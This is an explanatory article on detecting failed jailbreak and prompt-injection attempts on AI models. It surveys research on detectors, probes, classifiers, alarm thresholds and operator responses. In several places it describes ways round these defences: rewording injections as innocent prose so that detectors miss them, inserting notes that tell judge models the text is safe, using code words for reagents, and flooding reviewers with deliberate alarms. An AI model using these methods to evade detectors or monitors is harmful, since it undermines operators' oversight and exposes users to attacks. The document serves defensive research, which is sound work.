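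The pancake jailbreak counts as a failed attack because the model does nothing wrong, but it failed only because the user asked for nothing harmful. The same wording might succeed with a harmful request, so an attacker could test the jailbreak on a harmless one without drawing attention.

If ignored injections get the same replies as clean documents, a classifier that reads only replies cannot tell the two apart.

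Even a successful attack can be hard to recognise without its prompt. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector called Jev on attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which a model guards an access code. The reply "access granted" is an error only if the user did not enter the code. Without the user's input, Jev's F1 score at its default threshold was 0.095. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are right. Adding the input raised F1 to 0.716 but lowered AUROC by 3.8 percentage points, because the attacker's text also influenced Jev.

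Some replies fall between success and failure. In another test in *Just Ask Jev*, a model did not carry out an injected bank transfer, but offered to do so if the user supplied more details. The scoring rule counted the attack as failed because the model had not called the payment tool, while Jev flagged the reply as partial compliance. An injection can also fail to produce the result the attacker wanted but still spoil the answer, as Liu and Lao's altered pictures did.

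*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, separates injections that a defence blocks from those that the model ignores. Its automated attacker rewrites blocked injections to be stealthier and ignored ones to be more forceful. A defender who records only blocked injections would miss the ignored ones, even as they become more forceful.

### Two detectors and 3,900 jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on templates with a gap for a request. The researchers drew ten templates for each day, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining popularity, and filled each gap with a different harmful request. Another 900 jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The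 harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

WildChat also contained jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues found 54 by generating a reply to every prompt and examining the prompts whose replies a moderation tool flagged as toxic. This check would have missed any jailbreak that failed to produce a toxic reply. That jailbreak would have stayed among the "harmless" prompts, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be charged with a false positive.

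One of the two detectors is a fine-tuned language model that reads only the prompt. It was trained on one month of human-labelled data, then retrained every week on new prompts it had labelled itself. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for a version trained only on the first month's data.

The behaviour-based detector needs no labelled training data. It tests what a suspected jailbreak can do:

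1. Check the model's reply with a moderation tool, and stop if the reply is harmless.
2. Use a language model to separate the jailbreak template from the request inside it.
3. Put ten known harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different type of harm, and run them on Mistral-7B, a small open model.
4. Count the types of harm in the replies, and flag the prompt if there are at least five.

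The detector counts types of harm rather than harmful replies because the model sometimes ignores the new requests and answers the original one each time. All ten replies may then be harmful, but they contain only one type of harm, so the detector does not flag the prompt.

The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each detector caught. The false positive rate on the 2023 data was 1%. That data did not include GCG or AutoDAN, which are automated attacks. GCG tunes a string of characters that often looks like nonsense, while AutoDAN evolves readable text.

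| Jailbreaks | Prompt-based | Behaviour-based |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 data, all attempts | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| 2023 data, harmful output only | – | 95.9% |
| AutoDAN, all attempts | 9% | 40% |
| AutoDAN, harmful output only | 10% | 51% |
| GCG, all attempts | 12% | 59% |
| GCG, harmful output only | 14% | 79% |

The behaviour-based detector stops at step 1 whenever the reply looks harmless, so it flags no failed attempts. Its 81.5% comes entirely from attempts that produced harmful output. Dividing 81.5% by 95.9% shows that these were about 85% of all attempts. The detector missed all of the other 15%, or nearly 600 prompts.

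The prompt-based detector's near-perfect score on the 2023 data is probably due largely to repetition, since the 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts use only 74 templates. The GCG and AutoDAN attacks contained little that it could recognise. It caught roughly 6% of the failed attempts of each kind, estimated from rounded figures.

Among familiar jailbreaks, the detector may also miss failed attempts more often than successful ones. Prompts that drew harmless replies made up about 15% of the 2023 attempts but 43% of its misses. Piet and colleagues' percentages are consistent with only seven misses, three of them failed attempts, so the evidence is weak.

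### Is it safe to miss the failures?

Piet and colleagues give three reasons a jailbreak might get a harmless reply: the model resisted it, the moderation tool made a mistake, or the request was mild. They accept missing jailbreaks that the model resisted, because the model is already robust against them. They expect to catch the others later, when someone reuses an effective jailbreak with a more harmful request.

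Their follow-up only partly supports this. They put ten new harmful requests into each template. Templates that had first got a harmless reply were weaker on average, but some were still strong. Others had failed because they nearly filled Mistral's context window, the limit on how much text it can process, and left little room for a reply. Those might work on a model with a longer window.

The argument about reuse is reasonable for templates that spread widely, the kind Piet and colleagues studied, but it does not cover a jailbreak that someone writes for a single purpose. Relying on reuse also means that the detector can first catch an effective jailbreak only after the model has produced a harmful reply.

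A defender could reduce this gap by also running steps 2 to 4 on prompts that the prompt-based detector flags but that got harmless replies. Piet and colleagues think those steps take too much computation to run on every prompt, but this change would add only the flagged ones. The extra checks could distinguish the pancake jailbreak from one that the model resists.

### Ask the model more than once

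A single refusal is also weak evidence that a model is robust, because a language model's replies are partly random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) generated 100 replies to each unchanged request. The attack success rate was 100% when they judged the replies by matching keywords and 50% when they used a language model to judge them.

The choice of judge mattered even more for attacks written in less widely used languages. Keyword matching classified 96.0% of these attacks as successful, compared with 2.7% for the language model judge, probably because a refusal or muddled answer in another language contains none of the English phrases that keyword matching looks for. A defender who relies on keywords would record most of these failed attacks as successes.

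In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) sampled one to five replies per prompt from small open models. Sampling more replies revealed more harmful behaviour, with most of the increase achieved by about three replies. They recommend about three as a compromise between computation and coverage.

Three replies may be far too few for a well-protected model. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, there is only a 6% chance that any of the three will be harmful, and it takes 149 replies to raise that chance to 95%. So although sampling can reveal that a jailbreak sometimes works, a few refusals don't rule that out.

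Extra replies are most useful after a refusal, when the defender can generate them privately. They are less useful for the pancake jailbreak because every reply will probably contain a recipe, so the defender has to change the request instead.

Luo and Gowda also trained a detector on the words in the replies. It learned to associate phrases such as "here are" and "start by" with successful jailbreaks, so it flagged a refusal that offered the user a list of helpful resources. The detector had flagged a failed attack, but because of the reply's phrasing, so a harmless reply with a list could have triggered it too.

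### Input detectors can miss working and failed attacks equally often

A detector that reads only the input does not depend on what the model does with it. In June 2026, Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. The test had five steps:

1. Set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts.
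2. Add 210 injected instructions to emails and tables. Of these, 60 inserted scams or misinformation, and 150 changed the form of the answer, for example by asking for emojis or another language.
3. Run the detectors on these documents and on clean ones.
4. Ask two language models to summarise every injected document, whether or not a detector had flagged it.
5. Check whether each model followed the injected instruction.

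The injections worked 41% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 43% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B. For each detector, the table shows how often the injections it missed worked and how often the ones it caught did.

| Detector | Missed, of 210 | Larger model: missed / caught | Smaller model: missed / caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 143 | 38% / 46% | 43% / 43% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 117 | 44% / 37% | 41% / 45% |
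| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 199 | 42% / 27% | 44% / 18% |

For the first two detectors, missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones. The smallest detector caught only 11 attacks, too few for a useful comparison. Biswas concludes that the detectors do not selectively stop the dangerous attacks, so an operator cannot assume missed attacks are harmless.

A detector that flags failed and successful attacks at equal rates is partly useful for finding the failed ones. On the larger model, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 flagged about 40% of successful injections and 47% of failed ones, as inferred from Biswas's figures. It was no worse at finding failed injections than successful ones, but it missed more than half of each.

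The larger Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 14.5% of clean documents, so its alarms were some evidence of an injection. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of clean documents but only 32% of injected ones, so its alarms on failed attacks are not evidence that it detected them.

A further experiment suggests why the detectors missed so much. Biswas compared harmful and harmless wording, each alone and inside a document. Prompt-Guard-2 responded mainly to harmful wording and hardly at all to harmless-sounding instructions, even ones that took over the model's task. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average attack probability of 52% alone and 7% inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not have this effect, so the ordinary text around the instruction caused the drop.

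An attacker can exploit this by rewording an injection. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections as innocent prose and kept the versions that scored lowest. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, but the share of injections that worked on the smaller model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. Rewording therefore produced many more failed attacks, and the detector missed nearly all of them.

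A general-purpose language model can also look for attempted attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gave GPT-5 only the user's side of 91 jailbreak conversations. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when it also had a list of known techniques. These rates are hard to interpret without a false positive rate. Attackers can also target the judge itself. When Biswas added a note telling a language-model judge that the text was safe, the judge missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught ten it had missed.

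### Read the prompt and the reply together

A classifier that reads both sides of a conversation can interpret a reply that looks innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A classifier that read only the reply could misclassify it as cooking advice.

The exchange classifier checks the prompt, then keeps checking the reply against it as the model writes. In tests, people trying to extract information about weapons found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries. An older system, which checked prompts and replies separately, had 13 in 695,000 queries, about twice the rate.

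The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older system, so Cunningham and colleagues put a check that needs less computation in front of it. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, screens every conversation and passes on about 5.5%. A separate language model reads those conversations, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic, which developed the system, puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. The system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness.

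These results measure how well the system prevents harmful answers, not how well it detects failed attacks. The training labels mark whether a conversation contains harmful content that calls for a refusal. A pancake recipe inside a jailbreak contains no such content, so the labels do not train the classifier to flag it.

The same design could serve both purposes if a developer trained it to report both whether the user attempted an attack and whether the model complied. An attempt without compliance would identify a failed attack, which neither a harmful-content label nor a refusal can do alone.

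### Some internal signals favour failed attacks

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of finding prompt injections in a model's internal activity. They are among the few researchers to score successful and failed attacks separately. For each of two open models, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. The table gives the AUROC for each group of attacks.

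| Detector | What it measures | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Difference between clean and injected prompts at the last token | 63.7% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 98.0% |
| J-Lens | Concepts that the model might go on to express | 75.3% | 85.0% | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| Attention Tracker | Loss of attention to the user's instruction | 94.9% | 69.1% | 88.7% | 63.6% |
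| Role Confusion | Resemblance of the outside text to a system instruction | 82.2% | 63.1% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just met an injection | 87.3% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 61.5% |

Attention Tracker was best at recognising successful attacks on both models. A model has to draw on the injected text to follow it, and Attention Tracker measures the shift in attention towards that text. The shift may be small when the model ignores the injection. PIShield was best at recognising failed attacks, perhaps because a model that recognises an injection is also more likely to resist it.

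The exposure probe was trained to recognise injections whether or not the model obeyed them, yet it did better on successful attacks, so the training label does not fully explain the pattern. Developers therefore have to measure detection of both successful and failed attacks instead of inferring it from how the detector was trained.

The wording of the attacks may account for part of the difference. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, and these make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. They make up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, but PIShield's bias toward failed attacks was even larger there, so the stronger versions cannot explain the whole difference.

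A defender can also use separate detectors for the presence of an injection and its likely effect. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, do this with the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. If a head gives a share $S_{\text{ins}}$ of its attention to the developer's instructions and $S_{\text{data}}$ to the outside text, they calculate

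$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

If a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions and 10% to the outside text, $\rho$ is 0.75. If an injection reverses these shares, $\rho$ falls to 0.25. One linear probe uses the $\rho$ values from all heads to predict whether the text contains an injection, and another predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS makes both predictions before the model starts to reply, and rejects the input only if both are positive.

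This avoids refusing a user's legitimate request because of an injection that the model would have ignored. BASIS measures such needless refusals as a separate error rate. If an input triggers only the presence probe, the attack is predicted to fail, so the application could answer the user and still record the attempt.

Jailbreaks can leave internal traces even in models that don't refuse them. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in the early layers of eight models, including some without safety training. Their jailbreaks were mainly role-play and direct orders to drop the rules. None used automatically optimised strings, so the result may not extend to attacks like GCG, which rely on such strings.

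### Does the detector respond to the attack or to the harmful request?

Most jailbreaks in test collections contain a harmful request, so a detector can score well by recognising the topic. Such a detector would miss the pancake jailbreak and might flag a harmful question that involves no trick.

In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested 850 harmful requests with and without suffixes from an attack called SAA. They took the suffixes from an existing collection and did not re-optimise them for the new requests, so the suffixes are mismatched perturbations. The table shows how often an internal detector called MTK flagged the prompts, with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on real users' prompts.

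| Model | With the suffix | Without the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% |

On the two Llama models, MTK evidently responded to the harmful request, and the suffix hid that request from it. A defender using MTK on these models would get an alarm for nearly every request without the suffix and almost none for the attacks. On Mistral, MTK flagged requests with and without the suffix, which does not show what it was responding to. On Vicuna, it missed nearly all of both. The comparison removes only the suffix, so any other attack wording around the request may have contributed to the high detection rates.

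Tuning a detector to one attack can make it worse at detecting others. The detector MTK compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds of jailbreak fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change cut average detection of the other kinds from 47.2% to 9.5%.

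Windowed perplexity, a simple input-based check, did much better on the SAA suffixes. It measures how unpredictable each short stretch of text is to a language model, and the suffixes look like nonsense. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught every prompt in the original SAA collection on three of the four models and 25.2% on the fourth, Vicuna. But it caught only 9–17% on average across all 12 kinds of jailbreak, since many read like normal prose. The internal detectors caught at most 41.6% on average at the same false positive rate, even though some had an AUROC above 90%.

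A fuller test would combine both kinds of request with and without the attack wording:

| | No attack wording | Attack wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | An alarm is a false positive | An alarm shows that the detector responds to the attack |
| **Harmful request** | An alarm shows that the detector responds to the request | An alarm could be a response to either |

The most informative case for this purpose is a harmless request with attack wording, as in the pancake jailbreak. The evaluator should use the same attack wording with harmful and harmless requests, and match the requests in length and style, so that the detector cannot use these features to tell them apart.

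Separating successful attacks from failed ones requires a reliable judge. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. By that stricter standard, the other 37 attacks had failed.

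## Set alarm thresholds and respond to failed attempts

An operator whose detector can recognise failed attacks must still set an alarm threshold and decide how to respond to alarms. Both choices depend on how rare attacks are.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of which are attack attempts. If its detector flags 90% of the attempts and 1% of the harmless inputs, it raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day.

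Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attempts, $t$ the true positive rate over all attempts and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

| False positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |
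| 0.001% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |

The table assumes 90% detection in every row, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer attacks. If detection fell to 30% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, only 30 of about 130 alarms would be real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for computer networks, using the example of a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

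The false positive rate determines whether people can review the alarms. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, 42 people would need a full eight-hour day to get through the alarms at a 1% false positive rate. At 0.01%, one person could review them in about six hours.

Supporting a claim of a 0.01% false-alarm rate takes about 30,000 harmless inputs without a single alarm, preferably from the service's own traffic. Blacklight raised no false alarms on 10,000 harmless inputs in the test by Eykholt and colleagues, but such a result would still be compatible with 300 false alarms a day on this service.

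Sometimes only a small share of the cases that analysts review are attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a phishing-page detector that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. NIST (2025) reports that the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these cases, or about 2%.

### Check whether the attack worked

In network security, alert verification is a method for ranking alarms. *Using Alert Verification to Identify Successful Intrusion Attempts* (Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna, 2004) explains that an alarm can mean a successful attack, a failed attack or no attack at all. Its example of a failed attack is the Code Red worm reaching a Linux server. The alarm is correct, but the attack cannot succeed because Code Red infects only Microsoft's web server.

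A passive check compares the attack with a record of the target's software made before the alarm. It is quick and does not disturb the network, but the record may be out of date. It also can't show that an attack on a vulnerable machine failed because the attacker made a mistake. An active check examines the machine after the alarm. A scanner may test it for the relevant weakness, or a program may log in and look for traces of the attack, such as a file left by a worm. This gives current information, but some tests can crash the service.

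Kruegel and colleagues built a tool that tags each alarm as successful, unsuccessful or undetermined. In a laboratory test, an ordinary detector raised 6,659 alarms, and the tool kept only the 24 relevant ones. They then connected two deliberately vulnerable computers to the internet for 14 days. The detector raised 243,613 alarms, and the tool tagged all but 3,662 as unsuccessful. Manual checks confirmed that none of the dismissed attacks had worked.

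An operator who wants to know about failed attacks should use these tags to lower an alarm's priority but keep the record. Kruegel and colleagues also let the system suppress unsuccessful alarms altogether, which would discard failed attacks along with false alarms.

Checking whether an attack succeeded is harder for an image classifier than for a web server, because the defender has no correct label to compare with the classifier's answer. The defender can instead compare it with a second model's answer, the classifier's answer on a denoised copy of the picture, or a human reviewer's judgment. For a chatbot, a judge can read the prompt and reply together. For an AI agent that sends emails or makes payments, the defender can compare the agent's actions with the user's request, which is the closest equivalent to checking a server for a file left by a worm.

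Suppose that 20 of the day's 100 attempts succeed, the detector flags 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures, and the check is correct 95% of the time. Suppose also that the model answers every harmless input correctly.

| | False positive rate 0.01% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 190 | 10,089 |
| Alarms marked "worked" | 26 | 521 |
| Successful attacks among these | 17 | 17 |
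| Alarms marked "did not work" | 164 | 9,568 |
| Failed attacks among these | 68 | 68 |

The check makes the urgent queue much shorter, but it doesn't separate failed attacks from false alarms. Telling them apart requires more evidence of an attempted attack, such as an alarm from a different kind of detector or repeated alarms from the same account.

Attackers can abuse the check. Kruegel and colleagues warn that someone could set off an alarm on purpose so that the resulting test crashes a service. With AI models, a more likely problem is that an attacker wastes computation by triggering thousands of extra model runs. Storing recent verdicts and reusing them for near-identical inputs limits these runs, although a stored verdict may be wrong for a slightly different attack.

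### Four levels of response

Combining the evidence of an attempt with the verdict on the answer gives four levels of response.

| | The answer appears correct | The answer appears wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No sign of an attempt** | Level 1: keep only the usual logs | Level 2: correct the error, and examine a sample of such errors for missed attacks |
| **Signs of an attempt** | Level 3: record the failed attack, look for related inputs and test it on other models | Level 4: stop or reverse the result, then investigate the source |

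The numbers are only a default order of urgency, because an ordinary error in a medical system may deserve attention before a failed attack on a photo-sorting app.

The operator can treat alarms that remain undetermined as level 4 if the result would be hard to undo, as with a bank transfer, and as level 3 otherwise. A failed prompt injection needs a different response from a failed jailbreak. If a malicious email contained the injection, the account holder is probably the intended victim, so the operator should act against the email and its sender.

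### What each response costs

Logging is the least disruptive response. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of countermeasures that the US research organisation MITRE still updates, recommends logging inputs and outputs and, for agents, also intermediate steps, tool use and the agent's identity. It also recommends logging the decisions of guardrails, the filters around a generative model, and using the failures to improve them. The logs take up storage and may contain private photographs or conversations, so the operator needs to limit who can read them and how long they are kept.

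Rerunning a flagged input on other models can show whether a failed attack threatens them. If a service receives a million inputs a day, flags 10,000 and reruns each of those on three models, it adds 30,000 runs, or 3% of its daily traffic. Rerunning every input on all three models would add 300%. The extra runs should have no access to real tools or accounts, in case the attack works on one of the models.

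The operator can also make the detector more sensitive for an account that has triggered an alarm. This makes sense because attacks are probably more common among that account's later inputs. If one in 100 of those inputs is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false positive rate will be right in 48% of its alarms, compared with 0.9% across the whole service. Raising sensitivity for every account would lack this advantage and would let one attacker cause false alarms for other users.

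Limiting queries slows an attacker who has to learn from the service's responses. At 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 2,000 queries takes 20 days. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas and watching for attackers who spread their queries over many accounts or use stolen credentials. Like query-history detectors, limits may not stop an attack prepared offline. They also restrict legitimate heavy users.

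A false alarm does much more damage when the response is to suspend the account. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, suspension after a single alarm could lock out about 100 harmless users a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set when to respond. The operator of an AI service could suspend an account only after several separate alarms or a human review, and let users appeal.

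Retraining the model on recorded attacks may make it more resistant, but NIST notes that adversarial training requires a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Retraining the detector on recorded alarms is also risky because attackers influence what goes into the log. NIST describes an attack on spam filters in which the spam included long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and flagged more legitimate mail. Before retraining, the operator should check the labels, limit how many examples come from one source, and test the new version on trusted data.

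### Use separate thresholds for blocking and recording

An operator can tolerate many more false alarms when recording flagged inputs than when blocking them. Blocking a harmless input denies the user an answer, but the user usually won't notice if the operator only records it.

Let $p$ be the probability that an input is an attempt, given its suspicion score. Let $B$ be the average benefit of responding to a real attempt and $C$ the cost of responding to a harmless input. The response is worthwhile when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)C$, or

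$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If recording a harmless input costs one cent and recording an attempt is worth 99 cents, the operator should record any input with more than a 1% chance of being an attempt. If blocking a harmless input costs $1 and blocking an attempt saves $4 on average, the threshold for blocking is 20%.

On the service with a million inputs a day, the two thresholds might give these results:

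| Response | False positive rate | Attempts flagged, of 100 | Harmless inputs flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and check automatically | 1% | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Block | 0.001% | 40 | About 10 |

Using the stricter threshold for both blocking and recording would leave 50 more attempts a day without a security record, while using the looser one would deny answers to about 10,000 harmless users. Recording is also silent, whereas a block can show an attacker which changes set off the detector.

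A loose threshold for blocking can still be sensible when a successful attack would do great harm, because $B$ is then large. In a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around dangerous cybersecurity requests. The company blocks many requests in this margin that it would prefer to allow, including some harmless ones, and made the margin wider than for earlier models. A block under such a policy is weak evidence of an attempted attack, so an operator should require more evidence before suspending the account.

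### What companies report about acting on attempts

Published enforcement figures usually count accounts, which makes it hard to tell how many attacks failed. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers violations of several policies, including rules about where the service is available, so it is not a count of attackers.

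A more detailed Anthropic analysis from June 2026 covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose cases with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, so brief failed attempts probably left too little detail to be included.

Reports can also help other defenders. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted and says it hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and range from cyberattacks to surveillance and influence campaigns, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

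NIST reports that the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, in which people used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others. The company did not catch every attempt. According to MITRE, one man wore wigs in both his forged identity documents and his selfies, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million.

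Defenders also need a way to rank what they find. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, that combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores. A failed jailbreak would presumably get that rating too, even if a small change could make it work, so failed attempts need a separate ranking. An operator could base it on whether the same prompt works on other models or on repeated runs.

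### Attackers can set off alarms on purpose

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tests texts altered to set off a detector while the classifier still labels them correctly. In its scenario, a website's classifier checks posts, a detector examines the ones that pass, and a human moderator reviews those the detector flags. If moderators keep seeing alarms next to correct labels, they may stop trusting the detector.

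One test used AG News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic. The detector flagged 685 of 1,000 altered texts, and the classifier had labelled 673 of those 685 correctly. But the detector had flagged about 181 of the same 1,000 texts before the attack, so the attack added only about 500 alarms. At that 18% false positive rate, a million harmless posts would produce about 181,000 alarms, which would make the detector unusable on a busy site.

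Rusert counts all alarms on altered texts as false positives because the classifier was not under attack. That is right if the detector is meant to find attempts to fool the classifier, but many of these alarms are correct if it is meant to find deliberate manipulation. A moderator who sees only the text and the labels cannot tell an alarm the sender triggered on purpose from a failed attack on the classifier, since in both cases the text shows signs of manipulation and the classifier labels it correctly. The operator should record both at level 3 and later use the pattern of alarms to decide what the sender was trying to do.

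The wording of the alarm may affect whether people trust it. Rusert showed three people the texts with the classifier's and detector's labels and asked whether an attack was happening. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 87% of unaltered texts. The test used only 40 texts of each kind, and the three people often disagreed with each other. A message such as "possible manipulation, answer appears correct" might cause less distrust than the label "attack", but Rusert did not test this.

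Rusert's proposed defence ignores an alarm when the classifier is very confident in its answer. On AG News, with a confidence limit of about 90%, the defence raised the share of RedHerring texts that one detector left unflagged from 34.9% to 82.6%, averaged over three classifiers. It also reduced detection of ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. All of those attacks had fooled the classifier, so the test does not measure how much detection of failed attacks would fall. That drop could be much larger, because a failed attack often leaves the classifier confident in the correct answer, and the defence would then ignore the alarm. Lowering the alarm's priority instead would avoid losing it.

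Retraining helped less. After Rusert retrained another detector on RedHerring texts, the detector still flagged 84% to 88% of newly altered film reviews, compared with 89% to 97% before.

Attackers can also set off alarms deliberately to exhaust the people who review them. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who flood a system with inputs that increase the number of detections, so that analysts waste time on them. Attackers can do the same with AI agents by triggering many minor actions that need human approval. *Automatic alert verification NIDSs* describes how attackers on networks can use a high false alarm rate to overload staff and weaken the defence. Axelsson mentions an old rule of defeating burglar alarms during the day, when guards are used to false alarms.

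Suppose one analyst can review 240 alarms a day and normally receives 190. If an attacker deliberately triggers 1,000 more and the analyst picks alarms at random, each of the usual 190 has about a 20% chance of review. Grouping related alarms could reduce the 1,000 to a few cases if they come from the same account or resemble each other. The operator can also reserve review time for a separate queue of attacks that appear to have worked. Alarms that the attacker triggers without causing the classifier to make a mistake should mostly stay out of that queue.

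The analyst should spend some of the remaining time on a random sample of level 3 alarms. Otherwise, an attacker could deliberately trigger a large group of similar alarms until the analyst learns to dismiss them, then hide real attempts among them. The operator should avoid automatically lowering the detector's sensitivity when alarms increase, since an attacker could then disable part of the defence by triggering enough alarms.
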